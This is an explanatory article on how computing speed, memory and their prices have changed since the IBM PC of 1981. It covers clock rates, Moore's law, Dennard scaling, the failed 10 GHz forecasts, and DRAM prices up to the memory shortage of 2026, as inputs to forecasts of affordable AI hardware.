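# Computing speed and memory prices since the 1980s, and forecasts of affordable computing for AI

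## How computing performance and its price are measured

Since the early 1980s, the amount of computing that a given sum of money buys has grown by factors of thousands to millions, depending on the measure. Forecasters use this record to estimate when ordinary buyers will be able to afford the hardware for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). IBM (1981) announced the IBM Personal Computer on 12 August 1981 at $1,565. That price covered a keyboard and a system unit with 16 kilobytes (16,384 characters) of memory, to which the buyer attached a television set and a cassette player. Its Intel 8088 processor ran at 4.77 megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second), according to the Computer History Museum's *This Day in History*. Forty-five years later, HP's store page *Shop Intel Core Ultra 7 Laptops* lists a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and a processor that runs at up to 4.8 gigahertz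 (GHz, billions of cycles per second). Its top clock speed is about a thousand times that of the IBM machine, and it has about a million times as much memory.

A processor runs a program by carrying out small instructions, such as copying a number from memory, adding two numbers, comparing them, or jumping to another part of the program. Memory holds the instructions and data while the program runs. Main memory, usually sold as RAM, consists of DRAM chips, which lose their contents when the power goes off, so a computer also needs slower permanent storage such as a disk. Since a processor can work only on what it has fetched from memory, a useful description of a computer includes how fast it calculates, how much data its memory can hold, and how fast the memory can deliver that data.

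### Measures of speed

Clock rate is the number of cycles a processor runs per second. It is the easiest figure to find for an old machine, but it doesn't measure how much work each cycle completes. Carleton University's *IBM 5150 (Original PC)* rates the first IBM PC at 0.33 million instructions per second (MIPS). Dividing the PC's clock rate by that figure gives about 14 cycles per instruction. A current processor core can complete several instructions per cycle, and the HP laptop has eight cores, each of which can run its own program. IBM's history of the PC reports that in the decade after 1981 "processing speed", presumably the clock rate, rose tenfold while the number of instructions per second rose a hundredfold. Apple's specifications for its 2026 MacBook Air don't give a clock rate.

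Clock rate can also overstate a gain. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors, point out that doubling the clock rate generally does not double performance, because the delay in reaching main memory has shrunk only slowly. A processor with twice the clock rate loses twice as many cycles each time it waits for main memory. Designers compensate with cache, a small and fast memory on the processor chip. Danowitz and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the cache must quadruple each time the clock rate doubles to keep the share of time spent waiting constant. The HP laptop's 12 megabytes of cache are 768 times the entire memory of the base IBM PC.

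MIPS comes closer to measuring useful work, but some instructions do more than others. A modern processor adds two 64-bit numbers with one instruction (a bit is a single 0 or 1), while the 8088, which handles 16 bits at a time, needs at least four. Two machines with the same MIPS rating may therefore take very different times to do the same job. The industry later turned to timing standard sets of programs, such as the SPEC tests. To compare processors across decades, Danowitz and colleagues took machines with scores on two tests, averaged the ratios between the scores, and used the result to convert older ratings into newer ones. A series joined in this way is adequate for showing changes by a factor of ten or a hundred, but it is weak evidence for a difference of 20 percent.

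Computing speed for AI is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs performed per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.02. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of such multiplications and additions. HMC Tech's *MacBook Air 13 (M5, Early 2026) Specs* lists a speed of 3.23 trillion FLOP/s for the 2026 MacBook Air's graphics processing unit (GPU), the part of the machine that does many calculations in parallel. This is a peak speed, reached only if every arithmetic unit is in use on every cycle. Real programs reach only a fraction of it, and the fraction varies considerably between programs.

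A FLOP/s figure also means little without its number format, which is how many bits store each number. The MacBook figure is for 32 bits. Formats of 64, 16, 8 and 4 bits are also in use, and using fewer bits allows more operations per second but reduces precision. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven, while a 4-bit format has only 16 possible values. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, but many AI calculations work with far fewer. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic and makers of AI chips often advertise 8-bit or 4-bit speeds, so a claim that a desktop machine equals an old supercomputer should state the format used for each.

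### Measures of memory

Memory capacity is the number of bytes that memory can hold. A byte is eight bits, enough for one typed character. If a program and its data fit in memory, the program runs at full speed; otherwise it fails or has to use much slower storage. The amount of memory needed also depends on the number format. A billion numbers take up 4 gigabytes at 32 bits each and half a gigabyte at 4 bits each.

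Memory speed is measured separately from capacity, as bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that pass between memory and processor. Apple's *MacBook Air (13-inch, M5)* specifications give 16 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 153 gigabytes per second, so the machine needs about a tenth of a second to read its whole memory once. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so at most 38 billion numbers arrive from memory each second. The GPU's peak is 3.23 trillion operations per second, but a program can run far below it if it performs few operations on each number it fetches. Below about 84 operations per number, bandwidth limits the program's speed, and a faster GPU would not help. Bandwidth does not account for the delay before the first byte arrives, which matters for programs that jump about in memory instead of reading it in long runs.

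### Measures of price

Price-performance is the amount of computing a dollar buys, for example FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. It changes when either performance or price changes. In June 2026 Apple raised the price of the MacBook Air from $1,099 to $1,299 and blamed a shortage of memory chips, as ABC News reported in *Apple increases prices for Macs and iPads* (2026). The laptop's price-performance fell 15 percent, from 2.9 billion to 2.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar, although its hardware had not changed. (A separate section covers DRAM prices.) Purchase price also excludes the cost of electricity, which matters much more for a building full of GPUs than for a laptop.

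A price series has to hold a computer's specification constant, or at least record it, because makers sometimes reduce the specification instead of raising the price. The research firm TrendForce expected makers of mid-range laptops to shift from 16 gigabytes of memory towards 8 in early 2026, according to Club386's *8GB laptops may become the new norm, due to RAM shortage*, so a buyer might pay the old price for half the memory. TrendForce also calculated that the retail price of a mainstream $900 laptop could rise by nearly 40 percent if makers and shops kept their margins, as Evertiq reported in *Memory and CPU price hikes could push notebook prices up by 40%* (2026).

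Nominal prices are the prices charged at the time, and real prices are adjusted for inflation. Multiplying an old nominal price by today's general price level and dividing by the price level then gives the real price in today's money. The $1,299 MacBook Air is only 17 percent cheaper than the IBM PC in nominal terms. But Carleton University puts the IBM's price at about 6,100 Canadian dollars after inflation, and the MacBook costs less than a third of that at recent exchange rates. The adjustment matters less for prices that change quickly. If a component's nominal price falls by 20 percent in a year of 3 percent inflation, its real price falls by about 22 percent.

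### Growth rates and logarithmic scales

If a quantity grows at a yearly rate *g* (0.30 for 30 percent), then after *t* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t*. Setting that expression equal to 2, or to 10, and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives two formulas:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

tenfold time = ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*)

If price-performance improved by 30 percent a year, a hypothetical rate, it would double in 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years, and grow tenfold in 2.303 / 0.262, or 8.8 years. A thousandfold gain is three tenfold gains, so it would take about 26 years. When a price falls, *g* is negative and the same method gives the halving time. A price that drops 20 percent a year halves in 3.1 years.

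| Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) | Thousandfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 | 24.2 | 72.5 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 12.6 | 37.9 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 | 26.3 |
| 41% | 2.0 | 6.6 | 19.9 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

Long forecasts are sensitive to the assumed annual rate of improvement. A forecast that assumes 30 percent when the true rate is 20 percent will place a thousandfold gain more than eleven years too early.

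Growth this fast is hard to read on a chart with an ordinary scale. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches in a chip. AMD's Epyc of 2017 had 19 billion, according to Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*. On an ordinary chart ten centimetres tall, every processor with fewer than 190 million transistors would lie in the bottom millimetre. If growth were steady, that would cover roughly the first 33 of the 46 years. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as tall as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion. Steady percentage growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and a slowdown appears as a bend. The drawback is that large errors look small, since a factor of two is only about four millimetres on a ten-centimetre logarithmic chart of the same range.

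An average growth rate calculated from two end points does not show whether growth sped up or slowed down in between. Clock rate rose a thousandfold from the IBM PC to the HP laptop, an average of 17 percent a year over 45 years, but nearly all of that rise came before the mid-2000s.

### Moore's law

Moore's law began as an observation about manufacturing cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965), then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a maker should put on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also raises the share of chips that are defective, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected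 this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

Ten years later Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, analyzed the growth in components per chip since 1959. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes a factor of about 20 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines, which together account for a factor of 640 in a total increase of about 65,000. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and devices, chiefly from wasting less of the chip's surface, and Moore saw room for only one more factor of four there. He therefore expected the doubling to slow to about once every two years by the end of the decade. This revised version is what people now usually mean by Moore's law. From the 4004 to the Epyc there were 23 doublings in 46 years, or one every two years, as Moore predicted.

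Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which does not by itself determine speed or price. Moore separately forecast in 1965 that the cost per component would fall to a tenth by 1970. He also noted that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area, a relation that engineers now call Dennard scaling and that broke down in the mid-2000s. Danowitz and colleagues found that, with manufacturing technology held constant, processor performance rose with about the 0.37 power of the transistor count, so doubling the transistors raised performance by only about 29 percent. Rupp observes that by the time of the Epyc, the additional transistors were going into more cores, which help only with work that a program can divide among them.

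The doubling of chip density depends on growing research effort and is not a law of nature. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the number of researchers needed to sustain it is more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of the main semiconductor firms by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is uncertain. A working version of the paper reports increases from 8-fold to 26-fold across the industry, depending on which spending counts as relevant, and about 350-fold for Intel alone. The estimates also assume that transistor counts grow steadily at 35 percent a year, which is the continuous rate for the same two-year doubling shown as 41 percent in the table above. Even so, every version shows a rise in research effort. Firms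 sustained the doubling by spending more on it each year, and a forecast that extends the trend assumes that they will continue to find this worthwhile.

### Three meanings of "available"

Forecasts about computing often name a year in which some amount of it becomes "available". This can mean the year a machine of that power first exists anywhere, the year a large organisation can afford one, or the year an individual can, and these may be decades apart. In 2006, IBM recalled that not long before 1981 its computers often cost as much as $9 million and needed a quarter of an acre of air-conditioned space and 60 people to run them. It added that the PC processed information faster than such mainframes of the 1960s, for less than $1,600. The claim is anniversary publicity with no benchmark to support it, but it illustrates how households had to wait until 1981 for computing power that large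 companies could own in the 1960s.

If price-performance grows steadily, the time between an organisation and a person being able to afford the same computing depends on the ratio of their budgets. An organisation with $10 million has 10,000 times the budget of a person with $1,000, so price-performance must grow tenfold four times before the person can catch up. This takes about 35 years at the hypothetical rate of 30 percent a year, and about 27 years at 41 percent. The organisation's date also depends on how much it is willing to spend. If a government or company raises its budget tenfold, its date moves forward by the time price-performance takes to grow tenfold, while the individual's date stays the same.

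People can also use a computer without owning it. In 1965 Moore foresaw home computers "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", and people may be able to rent an hour on someone else's hardware long before they can buy it. A machine that individuals can afford can also later become too expensive for them. A buyer with $1,100 could afford the new MacBook Air at its list price at the start of June 2026, but not by the end of the month.

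## The clock rate of personal computers, 1981 to 2026

Between August 1981 and November 2004, the clock rate of personal computers rose about 800-fold, from the 4.77 MHz of the IBM PC to the 3.8 GHz of Intel's fastest Pentium 4. In the 22 years since, the record has risen only 63 percent. The table gives the top clock rate of each chip when it went on sale.

| Date | Processor | Clock rate (MHz) | Yearly growth since the row above |
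|---|---|---|---|
| August 1981 | Intel 8088 in the IBM PC | 4.77 | |
| October 1985 | Intel 386 | 16 | 34% |
| April 1989 | Intel 486 | 25 | 14% |
| March 1993 | Intel Pentium | 66 | 28% |
| March 2000 | Intel Pentium III | 1,000 | 47% |
| January 2002 | Intel Pentium 4 | 2,200 | 54% |
| November 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3,800 | 21% |
| March 2024 | Intel Core i9-14900KS | 6,200 | 2.6% |
| March 2026 | Intel Core Ultra 7 270K Plus | 5,500 | −6% |

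Clock rates doubled 9.6 times in the 23.3 years up to 2004, or once every 2.4 years. From the last Pentium 4 to the Core i9-14900KS, the doubling time was 27 years. If the earlier rate had continued, processors would now run at about 2,200 GHz, and light would travel 0.14 millimetres in one cycle, a small fraction of the width of a chip.

Growth before 2004 was uneven. Launch speeds make growth in the late 1980s look slower than it was, because Intel was already selling a 33 MHz version of the 386 when the 486 came out at 25 MHz. Clock rates grew fastest between the launch of the Pentium and January 2002, doubling about every 21 months. Over the next three years, growth slowed to a doubling time of 3.6 years before it stopped.

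Intel (2024) announced the Core i9-14900KS as a record-breaking chip, and its newer desktop processors have lower clocks. The Core Ultra 7 270K Plus, which Intel (2026) lists with 24 cores, has a maximum of 5.5 GHz. AMD's desktop chips have reached at most 5.7 GHz since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*. In early December 2026, one leaker expected AMD's next generation to pass 6 GHz, but another had already denied it. Roach (2026) reported in *Intel teases next-gen Nova Lake CPUs as Intel Core Ultra Series 4* that Intel's next generation should appear in January 2027. Its top model is rumoured to run at 5.5 GHz.

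The recent figures also slightly overstate the clock rates of newer chips. The Pentium 4 had one core, which ran at 3.8 GHz. A current chip reaches its top clock on only one or a few cores at a time. Danowitz and colleagues noted in 2012 that processors often reached their peak clock only when the other cores were idle.

### What raised the clock

A clock cycle must be long enough for a signal to pass through the longest chain of logic gates, the small groups of transistors that carry out elementary operations. The cycle time is roughly the number of gates in that chain multiplied by the delay of one gate. Designers can therefore raise the clock rate by making gates faster or chains shorter, and between 1985 and 2004 they did both.

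Danowitz and colleagues used their CPU DB database to separate the effect of faster gates from that of shorter chains of gates per clock cycle. Their unit was the delay of an inverter, the simplest gate, driving four copies of itself. They concluded that if clock rates had risen only in proportion to gate speed, the processors of 2012 would have run at about 500 MHz, some 30 times the 386's launch speed. Desktop chips that year ran at 3 GHz or more, so shorter chains had raised clock rates by roughly another factor of six.

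Some of the shortening came from faster circuits for operations such as addition. Much of the rest came from pipelining, which splits the work on each instruction into stages, so that an earlier stage can fetch the next instruction while a later one executes the current one. The 386 had two stages, and "Prescott", the 2004 version of the Pentium 4, had more than 30. Suppose a gate takes 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). With 100 gates in each stage, a cycle lasts 2,000 picoseconds and the clock runs at 500 MHz. Reducing each stage to 16 gates shortens the cycle to 320 picoseconds and raises the clock rate to 3.1 GHz with the same transistors.

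A long pipeline has drawbacks. Each stage does less work per cycle, and the circuits that hold results between stages use time and power. Processors also start on instructions before they know which way a program will branch. When they predict wrongly, they have to discard the unfinished work in the pipeline, and a longer pipeline holds more of it.

Danowitz and colleagues found that faster transistors and better design had contributed almost equally to gains in overall performance. After they removed the effect of manufacturing technology, performance had still improved about a hundredfold since the 386. That gain came from both software and hardware design, such as larger caches and circuits that execute several instructions at once or out of order. Several of these improvements do not require a faster clock, so they could continue after 2004.

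### Dennard scaling

Gates became faster because transistors became smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor so that it switches faster without making the chip hotter. Their rule keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant by reducing the voltage in proportion to the dimensions. The table shows one generation of this scaling, in which every length shrinks by a factor of 1.4.

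| Quantity | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | ÷ 1.4 | The maker prints smaller features |
| Voltage | ÷ 1.4 | The electric field stays the same |
| Current | ÷ 1.4 | A thinner insulator raises it 1.4-fold, a lower voltage halves it |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | ÷ 1.4 | Half the area, but a thinner insulator |
| Switching delay | ÷ 1.4 | Capacitance × voltage ÷ current |
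| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | Voltage × current |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | Each takes up half the area |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | Twice as many transistors at half the power |

A maker that followed the rule could double the number of transistors on a chip and raise the clock rate by 40 percent for the same power. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* does the same calculation in terms of energy. Each generation allowed 2.8 times as many switching events per unit of energy (a factor of 1.4 from the capacitance and 2 from the square of the voltage). Doubling the transistors used a factor of 2, and the remaining 1.4 went into the clock rate. The extra transistors also raised the number of instructions per cycle by a factor of about 1.4, so performance doubled every two or three years.

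The industry never followed Dennard's rule exactly. Danowitz and colleagues found that processors stayed at 5 volts until transistor features had shrunk to about 0.6 micrometres, in the mid-1990s, because other common chips used 5 volts and heat was not yet a problem. After that, the voltage fell only with about the square root of the feature size. From the 386 to the Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold, which under Dennard's rule would have cut the voltage and raised the clock rate by the same factor. Instead, the voltage fell about fourfold and the clock rate rose 200-fold.

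Danowitz and colleagues calculated that power per unit of area should then have risen by a factor of 16 × 200 / 4², or 200. The actual increase up to 2005 was about 32-fold, because designers had found ways to save power, such as stopping the clock signal in idle parts of the chip. By 2012 these savings had levelled off at about eightfold, which left less room for further increases in speed.

### Leakage and heat

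A transistor is a switch that turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through. This leakage grows about tenfold for every 80 to 100 millivolts that a designer takes off the threshold. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor of this type needs 60 millivolts to cut the current tenfold. This limit comes from the thermal energy of the electrons, so shrinking the transistor does not remove it.

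Lowering a transistor's supply voltage without lowering its threshold leaves less voltage to drive it, so it switches more slowly. Lowering the threshold as well preserves the speed but increases the leakage. One generation of Dennard scaling lowers a threshold of 0.3 volts to 0.21 volts, and each transistor then leaks roughly ten times as much. Earlier generations could tolerate such increases because leakage had been negligible, but by the early 2000s it was a substantial part of a processor's power. Danowitz and colleagues put it at around 30 percent of the power used for switching in a well-optimised design. A second leakage current, through the insulator, grew as that layer thinned to a few atoms. Makers could no longer lower the voltage much below one volt without losing speed or wasting power.

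The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is the capacitance switched, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock rate. At a fixed voltage, power rises in proportion to the clock rate. But a given design also needs a higher voltage to run faster, so its power rises with about the cube of the clock rate, as Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* explains. A 20 percent higher clock rate then takes 73 percent more power. Going from 3.8 to 10 GHz would take about 18 times the power, or about 2,000 watts for the Pentium 4, which Intel rated at 115 watts. Even enthusiasts who cool processors with liquid nitrogen reach only about 9 GHz.

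Signals on a chip's wires did not speed up as transistors did, so wire delays took up a growing share of each clock cycle. Nintil ranks this second, after heat, among the obstacles to higher clock rates.

### Intel's cancellations in 2004

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to Prescott, and its server version, Jayhawk, and turned to multicore processors. Nintil attributes the decision to the difficulty of removing the heat. In October Intel cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that it had already postponed to early 2005, and promised a larger cache instead. The 4 GHz chip would have run only 5 percent faster than the 3.8 GHz model that went on sale the next month, but by the cube rule it would have used about 17 percent more power.

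Danowitz and colleagues found that transistors kept getting faster after 2004, as gate delays continued to shrink, but designers went back to shorter pipelines that do more work per cycle and use less energy. The new designs therefore started at a lower clock rate and took years to match the Pentium 4's.

### The forecasts of 10 GHz and more

The industry had expected clock rates to rise faster than they did. In February 2002, *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002) reported that Intel engineers had run part of a processor at 10 GHz at room temperature. That part corresponded to a section of the Pentium 4 that ran at twice the chip's main clock, or 4.4 GHz in a 2.2 GHz processor. The experiment therefore suggested a 5 GHz product, a speed that desktop chips reached more than a decade later.

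The industry's joint forecast, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), went much further. In it, chip makers, suppliers and researchers from the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan listed what chip technology would have to achieve over the next 15 years for its historical trends to continue. The figures for high-performance processors include the following.

| Year | Clock rate (GHz) | Voltage | Maximum power (watts) |
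|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 130 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 160 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 190 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 218 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 0.5 | 251 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 288 |

The roadmap's clock rates grow by 21 percent a year, well below the 33 percent average from 1981 to 2004, so the forecast was moderate by the standards of the time. Intel was selling a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4 by the end of 2002, when the roadmap predicted 2.3 GHz, and the 3.8 GHz chip of 2004 came within 5 percent of the forecast for that year. After that, the forecast was far too high. The record chip of 2024 is still slower than the roadmap's figure for 2007, and the figure for 2016 is 4.6 times the 2024 record.

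Forecasts of clock rates were rising shortly before the rates themselves stalled. The forecast for 2005 was 4.15 GHz in the 1999 edition of the roadmap, according to the trade site Design & Reuse, and 5.17 GHz in the 2001 edition.

The voltage column helps explain why the clock forecast failed. The ITRS forecast of 28.8 GHz at 288 watts required the voltage to fall to 0.4 volts, which leakage made unattainable. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the same chip at 1.1 volts, the 2001 level, would use 7.6 times as much power, or about 2,200 watts.

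The roadmap described its figures as targets. It marked in red the values that no one knew how to achieve in manufacturing, and its introduction said that regarding every number as certain "would be a serious mistake". Later editions repeatedly lowered the clock figures, and by 2013 projected growth had fallen to 4 percent a year.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil nevertheless used such figures as data in a logarithmic chart of processor clock speeds in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to the chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed*, the figures for 1976 to 1999 come from a study of personal computers, and the "Data from 2001–2016" come from the table of on-chip clock rates in the roadmap's 2002 update. Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, was still presenting the 2001 figures in June of that year. When the book came out, the figures for 2006 to 2016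 were still forecasts, and Intel had already given up on 4 GHz.

The error doesn't refute Kurzweil's main argument, which was about computing per dollar, because that can improve even when clock rates don't. But anyone who had extended the clock-rate trend to predict when powerful AI would arrive would have been wrong by a factor of five or more within a decade. They couldn't have seen the problem in the chart, because its later points were extrapolated in the same way.

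### Performance without a faster clock

Processors continued to improve after 2004, though more slowly. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, a 2012 analysis, used 5,052 SPEC test results from 715 processor models to track single-threaded performance, the speed of a program running on one core. Between 1996 and 2004, mainstream performance rose 28-fold, or 52 percent a year. Over the next eight years it rose about 4.6-fold, or 21 percent a year, so the doubling time lengthened from 20 months to 3.6 years. The trend line is rough because the analyst drew it by eye through the results for common chips.

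Clock rate had become a poor guide to performance, as individual chips in the same data show. A 1.87 GHz Core 2 Duo from July 2006 outperformed a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 from February 2004 by 41 percent. A 2.9 GHz Pentium G850 from June 2011 was 3.9 times as fast as the Pentium 4, so it did more than four times as much work per cycle.

Experts disagreed about how much of the later gain was real. Bill Dally of the chip maker Nvidia put the growth at only about 5 percent a year, and a graph by Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that single-thread performance had begun to fall. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, make the gain harder to measure. Danowitz and colleagues found that scores on one SPEC test, Libquantum, rose 18-fold with no change in the hardware. Some compilers also spread a supposedly single-thread test over several cores. Rupp attributed the gains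 that appeared in 2018 mainly to such techniques. The 2012 analysis left out the six tests that seemed to benefit most from automatic spreading, but including them barely changed its conclusion. A rate near 20 percent a year for 2004 to 2012 is therefore more credible than 5 percent, although it still includes ordinary compiler improvements.

Later comparisons give similar results. Nintil used another test, Geekbench, to compare a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 with a 5 GHz Core i9 of 2019. On one core, the newer chip was 9.2 times as fast, a gain of about 16 percent a year, though its clock was only 1.6 times as high. On all its cores, it was 44 times as fast. Nintil points out that many of the techniques behind such gains can only be used once. For example, a processor that already predicts nearly every branch correctly has little to gain from better prediction.

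The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* analysed 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024 with a formula that combines clock rate, memory bandwidth and processor family. In that formula, doubling the clock rate raises the SPEC score by 15 percent, while doubling the bandwidth raises it by 65 percent. The title overstates the finding, because most of the results come from server chips, and newer designs usually have faster memory, so some of the gain attributed to memory may come from the design. But the result fits the long history of processors waiting for main memory. Memory speed matters even more for language models, because running them involves reading very large sets of numbers from memory.

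The other response to the heat limit was to put several cores on one chip. By the cube rule, two cores that each run at 80 percent of the original clock use about the same power as one core at full speed (2 × 0.8³ = 1.02), and together they can do 1.6 times the work. According to Gustavus Adolphus College, once the energy improvement per generation had dropped from 2.8-fold to 2-fold, a maker could power twice as many transistors only if the clock stayed the same, so it made sense to use them for twice as many cores. Intel's desktop chip of March 2026 has 24 cores, eight of them fast and 16 smaller and more energy-efficient.

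If 10 percent of a job has to run in sequence, 24 equal cores finish it only 7.3 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Because of it, web browsers and many other everyday programs soon stop gaining much from extra cores. The arithmetic of AI models is easy to divide among many cores, which is one reason AI moved to graphics processors with thousands of simple arithmetic units.

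Gustavus Adolphus College describes a third period, in which this approach reaches a limit. The energy improvement is less than twofold per generation, so a chip cannot use all its additional transistors at once within the same power. Designers can still gain by building units for particular tasks, which do more useful work per switching event but can't run every kind of program.

### The price of processor performance

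The economist William Nordhaus compiled the best-known long series of computing performance, which covers hand calculation, vacuum-tube computers and modern chips. In a 2007 paper, he estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the measure. The range is wide because machines from such different eras are hard to compare. The series also ends too early to show what happened to prices after clock rates stalled.

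Economists disagree about how quickly computing got cheaper in the following years. The US government's producer price index for processors fell rapidly until the early 2000s and then much more slowly, which suggested that computing had almost stopped getting cheaper. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the index had become misleading. It tracked the price of the same chip over time. Intel used to cut the price of an older chip when a better one appeared, but mostly stopped doing so from the mid-2000s. Buyers still gained because a new, faster chip cost about as much as its predecessor had, but the index largely missed this gain.

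The three economists instead estimated how price depends on performance across many chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) summarises their result, reporting that consumer prices for Intel processors fell by 42 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, while performance rose by 29 percent a year. The price series already allows for quality, so adding the performance gain to it would count the same improvement twice. The paper nevertheless presents these as two trends that both increased performance per dollar.

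If performance rises by 29 percent and the price of a chip stays the same, a simple calculation shows the price per unit of performance falling by 22 percent, not 42. The economists' method can produce the larger figure when faster chips carry a premium. Suppose that in any one year a chip with 10 percent more performance costs 21 percent more. At that rate, a 29 percent gain in performance is worth 66 percent more, so the adjusted price falls by 40 percent even though chip prices have not changed.

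The 42 percent therefore describes the value buyers placed on better chips, which economists need to measure inflation or productivity. A forecaster estimating how much computing a fixed budget will buy needs something closer to the plain calculation. A thousandfold gain takes 13 years at a decline of 42 percent a year, but 27 years if performance rises 29 percent a year at constant chip prices.

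## The price of memory, from the 1980s to the shortage of 2026

Memory became cheaper even faster than processing did. A megabyte cost about $6,500 in 1980 and about a third of a cent in 2020, a fall by a factor of roughly two million. The decline slowed after 2010, and in late 2025 prices began to rise steeply. By September 2026 makers were charging more than five times as much for a standard memory chip as in October 2025. The rise affects AI as well as ordinary computing, because large AI models need a lot of memory.

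### How a DRAM cell stores a bit

Each cell of a DRAM chip consists of one transistor and one capacitor, a pair of conducting plates that holds electric charge. A charged capacitor stands for a 1 and an empty one for a 0. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and the bitline, a long wire shared by hundreds of cells.

To read a cell, the chip sets the bitline to half the supply voltage and turns the transistor on. The capacitor and the bitline then share their charge, so the bitline's voltage moves up a little for a 1 and down a little for a 0:

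change in voltage = (*V* / 2) × *C*(cell) / (*C*(cell) + *C*(bitline))

*V* is the supply voltage and each *C* is a capacitance, the charge held per volt. If *V* is 1.1 volts and the bitline has four times the capacitance of the cell, the change is 0.11 volts. A circuit at the end of the bitline, called the sense amplifier, detects the change and strengthens it to a full 1 or 0. This also restores the charge that reading disturbed. Charge leaks even from cells that no program reads, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second, which is why engineers call this memory "dynamic".

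Such a simple cell is cheap to shrink. A maker pays mainly for processing wafers, the silicon discs that it cuts into chips, and the cost of a wafer depends only loosely on how many bits it holds. One generation of scaling halves the area of a cell, so a wafer holds twice as many bits. If the finer process makes each wafer 15 percent more expensive, the cost per bit falls by 42 percent. A maker that repeats this every 18 months cuts its cost per bit by about 31 percent a year.

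For decades the industry kept up roughly that pace. According to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), DRAM density in its best period doubled every 18 months, or grew about a hundredfold per decade, compared with a doubling every 24 months for processors. Buyers treat different makers' chips as interchangeable, so a maker whose cost per bit fell more slowly than its rivals' soon ran short of money for the next generation.

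### Prices since 1980

John McCallum, a retired professor of computer science, compiled the best-known record of memory prices, which starts in 1957. The table's prices up to 2020 are McCallum's, rounded. The last row uses the July 2026 price of the cheapest DDR5, the current type of PC memory. The memory sizes are rough figures for an ordinary new machine.

| Year | Price per megabyte | Typical memory in a new PC | Cost of that memory |
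|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $6,500 | 48 kilobytes | $300 |
| 1985 | $880 | 512 kilobytes | $440 |
| 1990 | $106 | 2 megabytes | $210 |
| 1995 | $32 | 8 megabytes | $260 |
| 2000 | $1.10 | 128 megabytes | $140 |
| 2005 | $0.19 | 512 megabytes | $100 |
| 2010 | $0.02 | 4 gigabytes | $80 |
| 2015 | $0.005 | 8 gigabytes | $40 |
| 2020 | $0.003 | 8 gigabytes | $25 |
| July 2026 | $0.011 | 16 gigabytes | $180 |

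Prices moved a lot within some of these years. In 1985, the price fell from about $880 to about $300 per megabyte. According to Jolt's *The Price of Memory*, the magazine *Creative Computing* predicted in 1981 that 128 kilobytes would "one day" cost less than $100, or $800 per megabyte. The price fell below that level about four years later.

Most of the benefit of falling prices went into larger memories. Between 1980 and 2020 the price per megabyte fell two-million-fold, but the memory in a typical PC grew about 170,000-fold, so the cost of a PC's memory fell only by a factor of 12. Software came to need more memory too, and a household in 2020 could not have run that year's programs on the amount of memory a PC had in 1995, however cheap it had become.

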